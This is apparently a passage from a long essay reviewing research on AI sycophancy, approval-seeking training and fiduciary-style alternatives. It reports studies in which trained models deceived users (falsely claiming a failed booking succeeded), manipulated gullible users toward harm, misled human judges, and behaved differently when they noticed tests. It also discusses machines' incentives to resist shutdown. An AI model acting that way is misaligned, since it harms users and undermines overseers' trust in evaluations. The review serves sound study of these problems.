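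In another test, they took up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the answers defer less to users' beliefs and repeat users' mistakes less often. The answers were more truthful still when they also prompted the reward model with a request for the truth. Selecting for raters' preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy in a model that starts out very sycophantic.

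The AI judges that some companies use can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a large list of values for 20 that would make such a judge favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that either emphasised one of these values or played it down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge emphasised the value. The effect is small, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. Among values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Still, the experiment used no thumbs-up ratings from users, so a provider could make its assistant more sycophantic just by writing "be supportive" into the grading instructions.

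Sycophancy can also rise without further training. When the same researchers tested 14 models with a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a person also raised it, even if that person wasn't the user, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis slightly lowered it.

This matters for assistants that keep notes on their users. The notes could help an assistant give better advice, but in these tests personal information made the models more likely to agree with things they should have questioned. A stranger's conversation had an effect too, so the models do not seem to have been responding only to the user. This is evidence against models having regard for a particular person, which a strict reading of Hardin requires.

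### When users' reactions become the reward

Unlike paid raters, ordinary users usually have a stake in the answer, and the model knows something about them. Their thumbs-up clicks are also free for the provider to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on those clicks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users played by another language model.

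Within a few rounds of training, the model learned harmful conduct in all four of the settings they built:

| What the simulated user wanted | What earned good reactions | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a temptation, such as drugs or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| To book a trip, when the booking tool had failed unseen | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
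| Advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| An opinion on a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Most real people would not reward a counsellor for encouraging a relapse, so in the first setting Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users respond well to such encouragement. They gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users and gave everyone else proper advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished these users.

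Standard tests often failed to detect this. The trained models mostly scored no worse than before on Sharma and colleagues' tests, and the scores did not change when only 2% of users were exploitable. A model can therefore have a low average score on a sycophancy test and still seriously harm a few people, who may be the ones least able to notice it.

This experiment has some bearing on a model's aims because the researchers let one of the models write private reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it planned to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and they compare it to how people justify what they already want to do. If the reasoning is taken at face value, the model encapsulated the users' interests.

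The model's behavior is better evidence. It gave trusting and independent users different advice about drugs, in each case the advice that would earn the best reaction, although drugs are as bad for one as for the other. An assistant would make that distinction if it served users' approval rather than their good. But the model may have had no goals and simply learned two habits, one for each kind of user.

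The experiment is limited by its simulated users and small models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, and the researchers call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic. They argue that their conclusion only requires a small minority of real users to react this way, which is hard to deny.

For real people, the closest evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. The 35 people who judged the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each. The 10 who judged the programs were computing or engineering students, and had ten minutes. Correct judgements earned more money. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but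 it changed the judges' verdicts considerably:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training | Rise in wrong answers accepted, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
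| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

Judges also became more confident that wrong answers were right. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model had learned to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the checks people tended to run.

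The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the training came close to rewarding programs just for looking right. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, since the students relied on a few simple tests of their own. The question-answering result is harder to dismiss because its first reward model was trained on ordinary users' votes about ordinary requests, the kind of data that companies use.

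To test whether the models meant to mislead anyone, Wen and colleagues used a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting deception that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but here it did no better than chance. Perhaps the models had no intention to mislead, or perhaps the method only detects deception that was deliberately trained. The experiment shows that approval and correctness diverged under fairly ordinary training, but it doesn't establish what the models were aiming for.

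### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

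OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days earlier. It traced the problem partly to the unintended side effects of well-meant qualities such as being supportive. OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes this admission along with OpenAI's remark that it trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called this first explanation "relatively thin" and was much happier with the longer one.

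In the longer account, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises it, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of its other reward models. Before the release, some of the company's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The reactions were good, and the company went ahead with the release.

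This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own product, not an experiment that changed only the clicks, so we can't tell from it how much of the flattery the clicks caused. But OpenAI had little reason to invent an explanation that makes its methods look so bad, and the explanation fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation.

The episode also counts against the idea that people simply like flattery. Users complained loudly about a model that had done well in A/B tests. Their complaints were closer to an informed preference than anything the company had measured, because they came from people who had noticed a pattern over many answers, while a click records a reaction to just one. But the flattery they complained about was obvious, and a subtler version might have gone unnoticed.

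### Do users prefer what harms them?

A Stanford team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky measured how flattery affects the people who receive it. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in 2025, and *Science* published the work in March 2026. The team first compared people with 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average.

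Part of the comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". When the researchers described plainly harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

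The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants read about an imaginary conflict and received either a flattering or an unflattering reply. In the third, KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in which they might have been at fault. People who talked to the flattering AI were more convinced they were right, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was up to 28% lower. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

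The preprint suggests that the effect on apologies may arise because the flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and paid less attention to that person's perspective. Cinoo Lee, a member of the team, told reporters that making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not help either. Jurafsky said that users know that models flatter them but are unaware that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic, as HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports.

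In these experiments, people trusted the AI more when its advice was less trustworthy. They were also willing to use it again, which undermines OpenAI's idea that people return to an assistant because it really helps them.

The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the Reddit majority is not an authority on ethics. Some of the harm from refusing to apologise also falls on the other person in the quarrel, so refusing isn't always against the user's own interests, though losing a friend over it usually would be. Participants would have reacted the same way if a person had written the same words, so the study is evidence about people's judgement and models' behaviour, but not about models' aims.

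Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with its assistant Claude for disempowerment potential, meaning the potential to lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't their own, or to actions they would not otherwise endorse. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, and this held in every subject area.

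Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In these, people who had apparently come to believe something false still rated the conversation above average, but those who had apparently adopted a distorted value judgement or acted on one rated it well below average.

A plausible explanation is that people don't notice when their beliefs are false, while a bad decision soon has consequences. Our user might give a high rating today to a conversation that praised the plan, and a low one after resigning and running short of rent. If so, users do penalise advice that has harmed them, once they have had time to find out. The data can't confirm this, because each rating covers a whole conversation and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a franker one. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. These findings describe users'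 reactions and don't show what Claude was trying to do.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

AI companies report large falls in sycophancy in their newer models. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a website that collects test results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in early tests with real users, sycophancy fell with GPT-5 by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A fact-checking note, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), attributes a similar claim to Anthropic, that its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. These sources repeat the companies' results second-hand, and the companies designed the tests.

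In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet, but also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only counts agreement with bad plans would not catch an assistant that overcorrects in this way, because a program that discouraged everyone, including users with good plans, would get a perfect score.

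Independent tests are less encouraging. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists results from April 2026, when somebody ran 100 test items on each model:

| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% |

With 100 items, each figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, but GPT-5.2 still did clearly worse than GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused the scandal. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, an article by Vladimir Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a broader re-test by Stanford researchers. They looked at weaknesses that earlier papers had reported in language models and found that almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first report.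 Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sensitive sycophancy scores are to the wording of prompts, uses three sets of questions and scores each by a different rule. In the first, an answer is sycophantic if it agrees with a statement that contains an assumption. In the second, an AI judge decides whether the answer endorses the user's framing, and in the third, an answer is sycophantic if it morally sides with the user. Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear and making them feel good in the moment. Cheng and her colleagues add what they call social sycophancy, the blanket approval of somebody's actions and self-image, which nobody can check against a fact. A company could reduce one of these without reducing the others. Praise for a user's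 courage would count as sycophancy for Cheng's team, but it might pass a test that only looked for false statements.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, so some of its improvement might appear only in tests. Williams and colleagues showed that an average can hide what happens to a few users.

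The causes of sycophancy also remain. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, Anthropic still lists choosing between answers among the jobs it gives to paid workers. It found that the model was its most aligned yet on an automated audit of behaviour, but that Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. Such misplaced confidence may well impress the same raters, though it isn't sycophancy. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 described results on user wellbeing, which covers more than sycophancy, as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5.

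The leading companies' newer assistants probably flatter less than their predecessors in the ways those companies test for. It is much more doubtful that assistants in general have become franker about people's own choices. Cheng's team found the most to worry about in responses to such choices, and our user's question is about one.

### Is one aim behind the agreement?

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy and compares them in a model across 948 situations in which a user applied social pressure. The modes produced very similar answers, and a program that saw only the text could tell them apart just 57.8% of the time. But the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the 14th layer onwards, and they relied on different parts of the model. These results suggest that sycophancy may not be a single trait, though people often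 speak of it as one. If it isn't, it is harder to think of as an aim.

This is the most direct evidence about what happens inside a model when it agrees with somebody, and it makes a single built-in wish to please less likely. Such a wish could still produce the different modes, just as a person who wants to be liked may use different abilities to laugh at one friend's jokes and apologise needlessly to another. The modes also respond most strongly to different inputs, so some of the separation between them may come from differences in the situations rather than in the model's reasons for agreeing.

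A test of a model's aims would have to change what the model believes about approval while leaving the rest of the request alone. Sharma and colleagues came close when they added "I really dislike this" to a request for comments, and the comments turned harsher. But the user's opinion was part of the request, so a simple habit of echoing opinions would have had the same effect. A better test would repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment with users in place of graders. One copy of a model would learn that people reward blunt criticism of their plans, and the other that they reward praise. Both would then read the same business plan. If the first copy criticized the plan and the second praised it, the model would be pursuing approval. If both copies brought up the savings, the users' approval would at least not have decided their answers.

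## Can an AI be trained to take the user's real interests as its own?

An assistant that pursued approval would have the wrong aim for the user. Computer scientists at Berkeley have described a robot that would have the right aim by definition. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with a problem for machines that learn what people want by watching them. A machine that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee and start making it for itself. "We don't want the robot to want coffee", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write. Their robot has one fixed objective, to do as well as possible for the human, and has to find out what that involves.

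Formally, this is a game with two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human values. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. At each step both players act, and both receive the same payoff, equal to what the result is worth to the human. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

In one of the researchers' examples, the human wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that took this as an ordinary choice would conclude that the human clearly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that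 the two matter about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second. Both players therefore have a reason to communicate, even though the payoff doesn't explicitly reward teaching or learning. Our user does something similar by telling the assistant that their partner has a good salary.

### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't reach the goal while it is off. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

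Suppose our user has started the business and lets an AI agent handle the practical side. The agent finds a workshop with a three-year lease. It estimates that signing is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| What the agent does | If the lease is good (0.6) | If the lease is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Drops the matter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
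| Asks a user who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the user's answer tells the robot something it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, letting the human decide is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the human.

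People make mistakes, of course. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, a good lease goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Asking is better than signing without asking, which is worth 2, only if *e*, the user's probability of error, is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the lease is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 0.5, signing is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Asking is better when *e* < 1 − *p*, so the agent should ask as long as the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 95% sure should ask only if the user is wrong less than 5% of the time.

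A designer might therefore want to make the agent very unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little confidence in its estimates is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

### When the user says yes to everything

The calculation assumed that the user was equally likely to be wrong in either direction, but a person's approval is biased evidence of what is good for them. Our user wants the business to work, so they might accept every good lease and also accept bad ones with probability *b*. Asking is then worth 6 − 4*b*. This is above 2 unless *b* is 1, in which case the user accepts every lease and asking makes no difference.

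The bias also affects how much the agent can learn from a yes. After the user agrees, the probability that the lease is good is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*b*). That is 100% if the user never accepts a bad lease, 75% if *b* is 0.5, and 60% if *b* is 1. An agent in an assistance game can discount the user's approval in this way, whereas standard training on approval rewards a yes whether or not the lease is good.

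The difference matters when the agent knows something the user doesn't, such as that the rent would use up the savings in four months. Suppose telling the user this lowers *b* from 0.9 to 0.2. The value of asking rises from 2.4 to 5.2, so an agent whose payoff is the user's has a reason to mention the savings. But the chance of a yes falls from 96% to 68%, so an agent that earns a point for each yes has a reason to keep quiet.

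To discount approval correctly, however, the agent needs to know *b*. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, report a general result that a person's values can't be identified from behaviour alone if the person may be behaving irrationally. A user who accepts a bad lease may have misjudged it, or may love the building and not mind losing money, and the choice looks the same either way. The agent therefore has to get its assumptions about human error from a source other than the user's behaviour. If it wrongly assumed that this user never accepted a bad lease, it would be certain, without good reason, that any lease the user accepted was good.

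Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures on Chatbot Arena suggest this assumption is doubtful for advice, since voters there favoured agreement more strongly on high-stakes claims than on low-stakes ones. In the original game, the human also knows θ, and θ never changes, so the game doesn't cover a user who doesn't yet know what would be good for them, or who finds after a year that they hate running a business.

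Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games are also hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. But the games they could solve were still far simpler than an ordinary conversation about someone's career.

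### Does such a machine meet Hardin's condition?

Hardin said he would not trust an automaton that would find out his interests and try to serve them. That automaton is almost the same as the robot in this game. His definition supports not trusting it on one reading but not on another.

On the first reading, the robot has no interests of its own that could contain the user's. A friend with business experience cares about the user's welfare alongside her work, her sleep and her wish to be liked. Her frankness means something because she sometimes puts the user's welfare first, whereas the robot has no other interests to put second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar contrast with economics, where an employer has to give employees incentives because people have desires of their own. With a machine, they think, the whole problem is that we can't tell it exactly what we want. We could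 doubt such a robot's knowledge or competence, but it would have no will of its own for us to doubt.

The second reading starts from Cook's example of a mother who values her child's welfare for its own sake. If she cared about nothing else, her concern for the child would still seem to be an interest of hers. Hardin's definition doesn't require B to have other interests. The robot also attends to the user's interests because they are the user's, at least in one sense. It makes paperclips only because this human values them, and would make staples if the human valued those more.

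The second reading seems right about containment, since having no other interests doesn't necessarily disqualify anyone. But the mother also has something at stake, because she would grieve if the child died. The robot has an aim, as a chess computer does, but whether it could be worse off if the lease ruined the user depends on the dispute about desires and feelings. Hardin's remark about the automaton suggests which side he would have taken.

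No provider's assistant is known to be a robot of this kind. Training adjusts parameters, and the resulting aim may differ from the one the designers intended, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin. Attempts to steer assistants towards users' real interests therefore mostly change what the training rewards.

### Feedback after the consequences

One obvious change is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the assistant, which sees the full list of features. In the standard training, a judge rated the assistant right after the customer's decision. In the other version, the judge first learned whether the product met the customer's need. A larger language model played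 both the customer and the judge.

When an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, the judge's satisfaction rose while the benefit to customers fell. That assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The assistant trained on later ratings told the customer that none of the three televisions had it.

The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people recruited online. They scored each decision by its real benefit. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when a £400 product was suitable scored 0.8.

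| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally when they made their decision, but customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing.

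A language model simulated the consequences during training, so nobody had to wait for real ones. The method can still work when the simulation is wrong. When customers rate an assistant immediately, their idea of how the purchase will turn out comes partly from the assistant, so it can raise its rating by raising their hopes. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said, so exaggerating no longer raises its rating.

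Liang and colleagues trained the assistants only on shopping, but the one trained on later ratings also became more truthful on general tests. On sycophancy, where lower is better, it scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the untrained model and 0.700 for the one trained on immediate ratings. These differences are small, as were the models, and real people took part only in the final tests.

Doing the same for a business plan would be harder. A list of features is enough to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but no list shows whether anyone will buy the user's product. The researchers acknowledge that situations with many stages would need a more elaborate simulation. A rating given after the outcome is also still a form of approval, though much better informed.

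Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that each provider offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next answer. To measure real outcomes, providers would collect reports from consenting users days or weeks later on such things as regret or progress towards their goals.

Late reports have a technical drawback, which engineers call the credit-assignment problem. If our user reports in a year that things went badly, the report covers perhaps three hundred conversations, and it isn't clear which of them to blame. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, at different costs:

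- Experts in psychology could identify features of a single answer that tend to go with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. This is the cheapest signal, but researchers would have to check that the features do predict how people fare.
- A second model could learn to predict from the early part of a conversation how the whole will turn out, and reward each answer accordingly.
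- People could compare entire conversations by where they led. This is the most direct signal and the most expensive.

One example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's unclear signals. Telling them once not to overthink it does no harm, but repeating that answer over several weeks can keep them from facing the truth. Rating each reply on its own would not detect this problem.

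### Training against flattery

Other researchers don't address the long term and instead train models directly not to flatter. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected in each pair. Sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers balanced the pairs so that the user was right in some and wrong in others, because a model that saw only mistaken users might learn to disagree with everyone.

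*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes another method, which trains a model on its own answers. The researchers asked a model a question plainly, then asked it again with a remark that the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained it to respond to the second version as it had to the first. This needs no human rater, but it can only make the model as frank as it was when nobody had expressed an opinion. It would help if the model overrates the plan because the user hopes the savings are ample, but not if the model also overrates the plan when a stranger submits it.

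*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model trained to resist pressure may also resist good reasons. If our user replied that a cousin had promised a large order, a good adviser would revise the forecast. The researchers built one set of training examples for withstanding pressure and another for accepting sound corrections, and also combined the two.

Removing flattery from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. OLMo 3 is a language model with published training data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during a training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For most pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, without anyone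 judging the answers themselves. When the researchers trained 15 models using different pairs of source models, the gap in sycophancy between the two sources strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a language model to search the same pairs for sycophantic answers and found very few. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs made OLMo 3 only slightly less sycophantic. Apparently a model can learn its teachers' habit of agreeing from answers in which no reader would notice it.

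### Aims in writing

Some providers now write down what they want their models to care about. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its contributors, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Under this constitution, being helpful includes weighing "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" (quoted in Storyboard18, *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*).

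OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says the assistant shouldn't agree to everything like a sycophant and "may politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests".

OpenAI's sentence permits the assistant to object. Anthropic's also includes the user's flourishing as something to care about, which is close to what Hardin's trustee adopts as their own interest. Either sentence would support pointing out the four months of savings.

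These documents can also affect the model itself. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. But reciting the text doesn't show whether the model holds those values, just as an employee can recite a firm's mission statement with or without believing it.

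### Advisers with a duty

The law has long required fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to act with loyalty and care towards the people they work for. Benthall and Shekman trace such rules back to Hammurabi's Code. The usual justification is that clients can't check the expertise they depend on or write a contract that covers everything the expert might do.

Benthall and Shekman turn these duties into questions for anyone who designs an AI system for an organisation with fiduciary duties. The designer first asks what setting the system works in and whom it serves, then assesses what is in those people's best interests and, if they conflict, how to combine them. Finally, the designer considers loyalty, which means that the system should pursue those interests, and care, which means that its makers should know enough to avoid foreseeable harm.

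Benthall and Shekman say a system has to assess only a person's interests in the role they have when using it, such as patient or investor, so its designer doesn't need to know what makes a whole life go well. The evidence can include what people do, what they say they prefer, and surveys of their well-being, but Benthall and Shekman find a weakness in each. Behavior can be a poor guide because people often want a fiduciary when they can't act in their own interest. Stated preferences change with the wording of the question, and well-being surveys may have little to do with the service.

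One of their suggestions is to keep what a person values but be more patient on that person's behalf. Suppose the user's choices imply that praise is worth 3 today and good advice is worth 10 in a year, but the user counts anything a year away at a fifth of its value. The advice then counts for only 2, so the user prefers the praise. A fiduciary assistant could keep the 3 and the 10 but count next year at nine tenths, which makes the advice worth 9, more than the praise.

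The law sometimes sets the standard for serving another person's interests. Trustees in many American states follow a "prudent investor rule", under which they invest in line with modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule", under which a court could find a company negligent for treating the time people spend on its service as a measure of what is good for them.

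Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, extends the idea to conversational assistants in general. He argues that an assistant that presents itself as an understanding adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. It should not prolong conversations at the cost of the user's mental health, and it should disclose conflicts of interest. If our user asked about small-business loans, for example, an assistant whose provider had taken money from payday lenders would have to tell them.

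Erickson gives no procedure for finding a person's best interests. He asks for good faith, allows for honest mistakes, and adds that what counts as a person's interest may differ between India, Germany and Nigeria. He also says the duty could fall on the companies that design the assistants, which answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. In Hardin's terms, such a duty would add enforcement to the provider's stake in its users, and it would protect an individual user whose departure would otherwise matter little to the provider.

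### Who decides what is good for the user?

The main objection to all of these proposals is paternalism. It arises even in the off-switch game, where a confident enough machine overrules a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the reasonable example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is 95% sure a lease is good for the user would also sign it without asking if the user errs one time in ten. If a good lease is worth 10, a bad one −10 and not signing 0, the expected value is 9 for signing without asking and 8.5 for asking first.

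That calculation leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. If making the decision is worth more than 0.5 to the user, asking is better again. An assistance game can therefore respect autonomy, as long as the human's payoff includes it. Someone still has to put a number on that value, and a provider whose agent favors acting over asking is the least suited to do so.

Anderson and colleagues reply that the user should choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does as asked, a collaborator who thinks along, or a coach who challenges. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change the mode. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because default settings and labels also steer people. Erickson likewise wants an adviser, not a moral authority. If a user asked about vaping, his assistant would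 explain the risks and still give the information.

A user who loves their plan has as little reason to choose the coach as to ask for bluntness. But someone who knows they get carried away might choose the coach before they have a plan to defend, much as people ask a friend to stop them from texting a former partner.

A related objection is that people disagree about what a good life is, so no provider could train a model on it without taking sides. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, responds by proposing that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We expect accountants to follow the standards of their role, and they can do so for clients with very different ideas of what money is for.

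Such standards can be checked, but they may ignore what a particular person cares about. Benthall and Shekman note that under the prudent investor rule, a trustee might not have to sell shares in companies that a beneficiary objects to on political grounds. Under a "prudent founder" rule, everyone might similarly be advised to save a year's living costs before resigning, which would be bad advice for someone who would rather try now and fail than wait.

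For most advice, however, the disagreement matters less than it first appears. People differ about whether our user should resign, but hardly anyone thinks the user would be better off not knowing how long the savings will last. An adviser can serve the user's interest in knowing this without a theory of the good life. A companion product can't avoid the question of what makes a life good so easily, because it has to decide whether to encourage a lonely man to go out more.

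Anderson and colleagues also consider the objection that following people's lives for months would be intrusive and the results unreliable. They want the follow-up to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They also point out that companies already optimise for signals such as repeat visits without anyone checking how this affects people's lives.

### Has the model learned the aim?

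A provider that did everything described so far would still have to find out what its model had learned. Alongside an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI reported that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle. Early results showed a significant improvement over its best system from the previous May. These results are useful evidence about behaviour, but a model that had learned to satisfy graders who use the Model Spec would do just as well. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 shows that this is a real possibility.

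Researchers can reply that no single test has to settle the matter. They can run the same experiment on a model's advice, and they can try cases that the written aims don't mention, where memorized examples won't help. The shopping experiment is slightly encouraging, since a lesson about televisions carried over to questions on other subjects. But the assistant trained on immediate ratings also carried over its bad habits, so a model can extend a lesson without having learned the right one.

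Test results also go out of date when a model is updated. Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update and publish whether the model has become more inclined to agree with users. Users can't do this themselves because they see only their own conversations and have no copy of the old model to compare with the new one.
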